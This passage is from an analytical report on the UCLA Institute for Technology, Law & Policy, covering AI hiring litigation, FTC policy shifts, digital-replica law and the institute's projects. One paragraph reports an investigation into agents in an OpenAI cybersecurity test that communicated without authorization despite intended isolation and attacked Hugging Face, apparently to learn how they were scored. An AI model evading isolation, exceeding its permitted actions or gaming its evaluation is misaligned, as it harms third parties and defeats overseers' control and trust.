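Workday's best defense would rest on the third condition, since quick screening saves employers money and may get applicants a faster answer. Selbst and Barocas reply that in discrimination cases the FTC has asked whether the harm is "strictly necessary to achieve the benefits". The FTC would therefore compare the software with a version that is just as fast but less biased. If Workday could build that version, the defense would probably fail.

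Mobley's case has advanced considerably without the FTC, however, which complicates the article's argument. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that harm a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that employment discrimination law also covers an employer's "agent", and that Workday took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs in a separate suit argue that another vendor, Eightfold, is a consumer reporting agency with duties of transparency.

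So the gap for hiring vendors is smaller than it looked in 2023, but it hasn't closed, because the agency theory has only gotten Mobley past the early stages of his case. Even Chang, who defends the theory, would exclude vendors that merely supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. The theory also doesn't address the phone.

The bigger setback for Selbst and Barocas came from the FTC. In January 2020, on the day of the institute's first symposium, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter gave a speech at UCLA Law, *Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on Algorithmic and Economic Justice*. She proposed using the unfairness power against "algorithmic injustice", according to the trade group CDIA. In 2022 the FTC asked for comments on possible rules against algorithmic discrimination and claimed for the first time, in an enforcement action, that discrimination could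 violate the FTC Act.

The federal government reversed course in 2025. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December the FTC cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency did so because it concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the settlement burdened innovation without helping consumers. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to demand evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power again (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

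Selbst and Barocas recommended that the FTC build up its policy on biased AI through guidance and settlements, as it had done for data security. Rytr was not a discrimination case, but it exposes a weakness in the article's plan, which is that new commissioners can undo both guidance and settlements.

In July 2026 the FTC went further and opened for public comment a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC says companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the proposal singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.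 EPIC objected that obeying a state law isn't deceptive and that only Congress can override the states.

The FTC, which was supposed to fight algorithmic bias, had begun using Section 5 of the FTC Act to threaten companies for complying with rules against such bias. Selbst and Barocas had praised Section 5 for its flexibility, but that flexibility also allowed different commissioners to use it this way. Their reading of the statute may still be right, and a future FTC could adopt it.

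### Powles on safeguards that nobody applied

Selbst and Barocas write that "a new technological reality means new gaps to fill". Powles is suspicious of this framing. In UCLA Law's article *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, which quotes her as the institute's executive director, she rejects the common story that technology moves too fast for lawmakers to keep up. In her view, many familiar safeguards could have applied to AI, but governments never put them into practice. People expect close oversight of medicines, cars and food, but AI systems have entered schools and workplaces with very little.

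She takes her main example from UNESCO's education leadership. ChatGPT reached millions of students with almost no review, even though a new textbook often has to pass several levels of review before a school can use it.

The obvious objection is that a chatbot isn't much like a textbook. Reviewers can read a whole textbook, but they can't read everything ChatGPT will tell students, because it answers each one differently. OpenAI can also change the model in the middle of a school year, so the version a review board approved in the fall might no longer be in use by spring.

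But this only rules out copying the textbook procedure exactly. Drug regulators can't predict how each patient will react either, so they ask for trials before a drug goes on sale and watch for side effects afterwards. A school system could ask an AI company for the same kind of evidence.

It is less clear which kind of safeguard Powles wants, because the industries she mentions work under very different ones. New drugs need government approval before sale, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting safety standards. Requiring approval would transform the AI industry, while self-certification might add little to what the largest companies already do. Powles says she doesn't want to slow innovation, which suggests she wants something lighter than drug approval.

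Mobley's case supports part of her argument, since a court is applying a 1964 civil rights law to software that did not exist then. Villasenor also thinks existing law can handle much of what AI does, but he would mostly wait until someone has found a fault, while Powles wants products checked before they reach people. Selbst put the underlying question, "What about AI is really new?", to students in the AI law course he first taught in spring 2025.

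Powles has set out three challenges for the institute's research:

- how to make information policy resilient, including privacy, intellectual property, internet governance and cybersecurity
- how law and engineering should respond to the conflict between AI's demand for energy and environmental limits
- how communities can decide what happens to their cities as companies bring in driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and data centers

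The agenda is broad for such a small team. It also includes little on how advanced models behave, the main concern of AI safety researchers.

### Ahmed on the ideas behind AI safety

Ahmed studies those researchers as a community and asks how their ideas became so influential. She explained her views in *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview she gave to UCLA DataX while she was a postdoctoral scholar there.

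She came to the subject through research on China. American officials and technology companies often describe AI as an arms race between the two countries, but people in China often tell her that the idea doesn't shape the debate there. She sees a precedent in the 1980s, when Japan started a large AI program to make up for a shrinking workforce and help care for the elderly. By her account, people at Stanford and in the US military presented it, with little evidence, as a plan for military domination, and the alarm helped raise money for the Pentagon's research agency.

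More recently, the race has been for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would outperform people at most tasks. Ahmed says some people believe AGI would solve every social problem, while others consider it pseudoscience. She objects that the first view attracts far more funding than work on the harms AI already causes.

She also thinks the press makes AI safety look more like a consensus than it is. Philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and some of those journalists arrive with views shaped by the AI safety field. She estimates that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from that field. She wants policymakers who consult technical experts to consult experts on AI's social effects "equally, if not first".

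Some of this evidence is weak. A paid fellowship doesn't show that a journalist's coverage changed, and Time's list is meant to measure influence, so the field's strong showing may reflect its actual influence. She also groups together people who disagree. Many safety researchers fear AGI rather than expecting it to bring utopia, and some want companies to stop trying to build it. Her point about expertise is stronger, because knowing how to build a model doesn't qualify anyone to predict its effect on a labor market.

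Ahmed gave a talk called "Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment" to the institute's research group in 2025–26, according to the institute's schedule, which gives only the title. The subject fits her other work, since aligning AI with human values requires deciding whose values count. She also directs think/nav AI Research, but the institute does not appear to have published a description of the project, so its subject and funding are unclear.

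She is a critic of alignment research, and her work engages with it more closely than anything else at the institute. The institute's engineering projects are about reliability and authenticity rather than alignment. They include Peng's work on hallucinations and a project by Yuan Tian to watermark images so that a court can tell whether anyone has altered them.

Safety researchers could reply to Ahmed that AI systems already misbehave in the ways they warned about, and that people can worry about this without believing in AGI. The attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 is good evidence for this. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on a message board without authorization, although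 OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

This attack was a present harm, so it is hard to treat misbehaving AI as a distraction from present harms. EPIC, whose usual concerns include fraud and job discrimination, cites the attack as a reason to regulate AI companies. The investigation also needed technical experts to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done and why.

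Ahmed could accept all of this and keep much of her argument. One attack doesn't show that safety research gets the right share of the money, or that its leading figures should advise governments on schools and jobs. She would also want other experts consulted on whether OpenAI should have run the test with the safeguards it had and who should pay for the damage, because these are questions about institutions and law.

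## What has the institute itself done, and did it change anything?

The institute has taken far fewer public positions than its members have. Since 2023 it has sent comments to two agencies and a brief to one court, and students in its Information Policy Lab have done policy work for outside groups. No law or regulation has clearly changed as a result. Its effect on students is easier to show, since about 300 engineers took an ethics course it designed.

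### Filings

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public how copyright law should treat AI. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy answered that Congress should amend the Copyright Act to make clear that AI-generated works get no protection. It reasoned that Congress clearly didn't have such works in mind when it passed the act in 1976. Student researchers led the drafting of the response.

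The Office agreed with only half of this. In January 2025, in the copyrightability part of its AI study, it concluded that a work needs a human author and that prompts alone are generally not enough to make someone an author. But it thought existing law already required this, so Congress didn't need to act. The institute can't take much credit for the half the Office accepted, because the Office had told applicants in March 2023, before it asked for comments, that it would not register purely machine-made material.

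Ownership is harder to determine when a work combines human and AI-made material. Someone who arranges AI-made pictures into a comic, for example, can own the text and the arrangement but not the pictures. In August 2026, McKenna went on NPR to discuss a lawsuit over who owns AI-generated characters, according to the institute.

The institute's court brief, from late 2023, was about digital locks rather than AI. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the locks on copyrighted works or distributing tools to break them, even for uses that copyright law allows. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, challenged these rules in *Green v. Department of Justice*. The brief supported him and argued that the Constitution requires fair use (the right to use parts of a work without permission, such as for criticism) and that the rules therefore violate the First Amendment. McKenna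 and his UCLA colleague Neil Netanel signed it, as did Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley and Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard.

The challengers lost in August 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington held that they had not shown that the rules restrict enough protected speech to be invalid as a whole. Someone whose own speech the rules prevent could still bring a narrower challenge, but the brief had asked the court to strike the rules down entirely.

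In July 2024 the institute argued to California's privacy agency that the state's consumer privacy law should let people find out whether their personal information was used to train a generative AI system. That September the governor signed Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The bill was already before the legislature when the institute wrote to the agency. It also does less than the institute wanted, because developers don't have to tell people whether their own information is in the data.

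A February 2024 policy brief about regulators that use AI to enforce the law is harder to judge because it offers points for agencies to consider and doesn't propose a particular rule.

### How the Information Policy Lab works

The Lab is a law school course that the institute launched in 2023. It had 12 students in 2023–24, and its topic changes from year to year. Students research a current policy question, meet people who work on it, and write for an audience outside the university.

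In the 2025 course, which Melodi Dinçer redesigned, students spent the first half of the semester learning about privacy law, data brokers and the differences between state privacy statutes. In the second half they worked in groups for government and nonprofit partners. They also wrote short articles for the public. Tech Policy Press' *UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy* lists several, including one on why people can't get their data deleted from AI models.

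The institute makes its strongest claim of influence for the first year's work. Students wrote a guide to policies that would make online platforms support journalism, and the institute's *ITLP For Students* calls it "a valuable resource" for developing a California bill on the subject. That is plausible, because the institute had good access to the legislators. It hosted the state Senate Judiciary Committee for a hearing on journalism in the fall of 2023, and in August 2024 it published an analysis of the legal risks of two journalism bills. But the claim is the institute's own, and the bill never became law. Its author dropped it in August 2024, after Google and the state agreed on a funding deal instead.

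One group of students in the 2025 Lab drafted the model bill against automated pay-setting. Their client was an organization that represents gig workers, such as drivers who find jobs through an app, and they tailored the bill to those workers' needs. The institute did not name the client or any state the bill was meant for, so it is hard to tell whether any legislator has used it.

### The Delete Act comment

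The Lab's other main project in 2025 is better documented. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. California's Delete Act requires the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to run a website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where residents can tell all registered brokers at once to delete their data. The agency's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for Proposed DROP Regulations* (2025) invited comments on the draft rules from April 25 to June 10.

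Many of the comments came from industry. Moloney (2025), in *American Fintech Council Public Comment on Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, objected that brokers would have to delete a record whenever more than half of the identifying details matched. Experian, the credit bureau, gave the example of a Mary Smith who provides her name, date of birth and zip code. A broker would have to delete the records of every Mary Smith in that zip code, and of everyone there who shares her date of birth.

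The Lab's 25-page comment, which the agency published together with Moloney's, was more favorable to the agency. The Lab asked for a system that ordinary people could use without getting stuck in legal or technical detail, proposed wording for the rules, and called for real penalties for brokers that ignore them.

It also warned the agency that brokers might sue, arguing that selling data is a form of speech and that an order to delete it restricts what they can say. The comment predicted that the rules would probably survive the intermediate test that courts usually apply to limits on commercial speech, but would probably fail the strictest test. It therefore advised the agency not to write rules that depend on the data's content or on who is selling it.

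The advice is sensible, but the agency can follow it only partly. The Delete Act applies only to data brokers, so a broker could argue that the legislature had already singled out one kind of speaker.

The California Privacy Protection Agency revised its draft in response to public comments, and its board adopted the rules on September 26, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click Data Deletion* (2025). The Lab may have contributed to the changes, but the agency's *FSOR Appendix A*, which answers the comments over 53 pages, identifies them by number and not by author, so it doesn't show whether the Lab did.

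### Digital replicas

In spring 2026 Powles and Dinçer taught the Lab, which turned to digital replicas. Anyone with a few seconds of audio or video can now copy a person's voice or face using ordinary software. The students asked whether the law protects people against this and whether the protection works in practice. UCLA Law lists four organizations that worked with the institute on the project: the National Association of Voice Actors, the Center for Humane Technology, Tech Justice Law and the Consumer Federation of America.

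The institute has published little about the Digital Likeness Initiative that Dinçer directs, but Tech Justice Law, where she was policy counsel in October 2025, has described the legal gap. In nearly every state, people can already sue a company that puts their face in an advertisement or on a coffee mug without permission. Other laws cover sexual deepfakes and scams. Tech Justice Law's *My Likeness, My Right* (2026) argues that these laws mostly treat the harm as lost money and neglect the damage to a person's dignity and reputation.

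Suppose a student makes a fake video of a classmate saying something cruel and posts it for free. He isn't advertising anything, the video isn't sexual, and the classmate hasn't lost any money. She might be able to sue for defamation or emotional distress, but those claims can be hard to win, and neither gives her a general right to control copies of herself.

Tech Justice Law's model bill would give her that right, whether or not she is famous. She could also sue the developers of technology that makes such replicas possible. The bill protects parody, satire and newsworthy uses, but courts would still have to decide what counts as satire. A developer might also be liable for what a stranger did with a general-purpose tool.

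The bill bases the right on dignity instead of property because a property right can be sold, and its drafters don't want to encourage a market in people's likenesses. That may suit the classmate better than it suits a voice actor, who sells the use of her voice for a living and may want a right she can license.

Congress is considering the property approach. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would give every individual a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Individuals could enforce this right against people and companies that make or distribute unauthorized replicas (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The bill would probably cover the classmate too, so the gap would narrow a lot if it became law.

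Legislators introduced an earlier version of Tech Justice Law's bill in Georgia and Minnesota in 2025 and the current one in Kansas in 2026. The institute probably can't take credit for the bill, although Dinçer works on the same subject in both places. Tech Justice Law claims the bill as its own work and doesn't mention UCLA. The 2025 bills also came before the Lab's project, and Tech Justice Law's *Protecting Digital Likeness* dates the current version to February 1, 2026, when the students had probably done little of their research.

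### Detecting hallucinations with AMRFact

The institute's best-documented engineering project is AMRFact, which Nanyun Peng's group presented at a major computational linguistics conference in 2024. It checks whether an AI-written summary agrees with the document it summarizes. Training a program to do this requires many examples of false summaries. Earlier methods tended to produce clumsy sentences or cover only a few kinds of error, and a program trained on clumsy sentences may learn to spot bad writing instead of false statements.

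AMRFact gets around this by changing the meaning of a sentence before changing its words. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation, a way of drawing a sentence as a diagram of who did what to whom. Take the sentence "The council rejected the mayor's budget on Tuesday":

1. Software turns an accurate summary into a diagram. Here, "reject" is the action, the council performs it, the budget is its object, and Tuesday is the time.
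2. It then introduces an error into the diagram. It might replace "reject" with "approve", swap the council and the mayor, change the day, or add a detail that isn't in the article.
3. Another program turns the altered diagram back into a sentence, such as "The council approved the mayor's budget on Tuesday." The result reads well but is false.
4. A filter throws out bad examples, including sentences that still mean the same as the original and ones that have drifted too far from the article.
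5. The researchers train a classifier on the accurate and false summaries together with their source articles. It can then judge summaries it has never seen.

The researchers reported in 2024 that AMRFact clearly outperformed earlier systems on AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries that people have checked for errors. Language models have changed so much since then that this result is weak evidence of how AMRFact would compare with today's methods.

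The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy said the project would help it lead policy discussions on the responsible professional use of AI. The project is only loosely connected to responsible use by lawyers. Their best-known problem with AI is invented citations, and a tool that compares a summary with its source can't help much when the source doesn't exist.

### Watermarking images

Yuan Tian's project dealt with deepfakes. In 2024 the institute believed there was no reliable way to detect whether AI had made a picture, so Tian set out to protect genuine pictures instead. Her system would add a watermark to image data and make the image harder to manipulate. This could give courts some assurance that nobody had used AI to alter a marked image.

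The system can't detect AI-made content. If a lawyer shows the court an unmarked photograph, the missing watermark doesn't show that it is fake, because most genuine photographs don't have one either. Even a valid watermark would only show that the image hasn't changed since the watermark was added. A person could photograph a deepfake on a screen, and the new photograph would have an intact watermark. The method would therefore be most useful for devices such as police body cameras, where the court knows who made the recording and when the watermark was added.

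Neither project appears in the institute's report for the following year. A study with the nonprofit Report for America is also missing from it. That study was supposed to recommend defenses against AI disinformation in local races before the November 2024 election. Work may have continued without the institute reporting it, and Peng and Tian have their own research groups. It is unclear how much the institute contributed to either project beyond its affiliation with the professors.

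Tian did continue her work on privacy enforcement. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy lists a 2025 paper of hers, then under review, on automatically finding violations of Europe's consent rules. The topic fits the purpose of the institute's National Science Foundation grant.

### Teaching

UCLA's engineering school asked the institute to develop an ethics course for computer science students, and the doctoral student Alessia Zornetta wrote the curriculum. The course covers ethical theory, bias, privacy and responsible AI development. Students debate, write essays and do team projects on AI ethics. Enrollment rose from 80 in the first quarter to 100 in the second and 120 in the third.

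The institute takes the growth as a sign of strong demand for ethics teaching, but some of it may come from students who need to fulfill the engineering school's writing requirement, which one version of the course satisfies. Students in the course may go on to build AI systems, and few of them would otherwise encounter the institute's work. Nobody has published evidence on whether the course affects what they do later.

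Selbst's Artificial Intelligence Law course begins with how AI affects existing areas of law, including accident law, employment discrimination and free speech, and ends with the European Union's AI Act. When he first taught it, in spring 2025, he tried out a casebook he is writing with Paul Ohm of Georgetown and Margot Kaminski of Colorado. If other law schools adopt the book, it could reach far more students than the course. The law school also offers a specialization in technology law, which 22 students completed that spring.

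### Conferences and events

The institute's biggest recent event was the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which brought nearly 200 people to UCLA on May 29 and 30, 2025. Scholars go there mainly to discuss one another's unpublished papers. The program also included a panel on California privacy law with Jennifer Urban, who chaired the state's privacy agency. The comment period on the Delete Act rules was still open at the time. The institute has access to the officials it wants to persuade, but Urban's appearance doesn't mean she took its advice.

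The institute's Research Group meets every two weeks to discuss unfinished work by scholars from across Southern California. Its speakers in 2025–26 ranged from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, to Frances Hung, a second-year law student. According to the institute, Hung's paper argued that AI should ask questions of people who seek legal help from it. Such questions could help a tenant facing eviction, who may not know which facts matter and might leave out the one that would win the case.

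The institute's public events drew a total audience of 1,157 in 2023–24, including 85 for Representative Ted Lieu's talk on his bill to create a national AI commission. In October 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission, discussed AI and communications at an institute event. In November, Ben Saul, the United Nations expert on human rights and counterterrorism, joined a panel on AI and the war in Gaza.

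In April 2026 the institute co-hosted a screening of *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that traces AI's roots to eugenics. Powles moderated the discussion afterwards. The institute announced a panel of four scholars, two of whom, including Ahmed, appear in the film.
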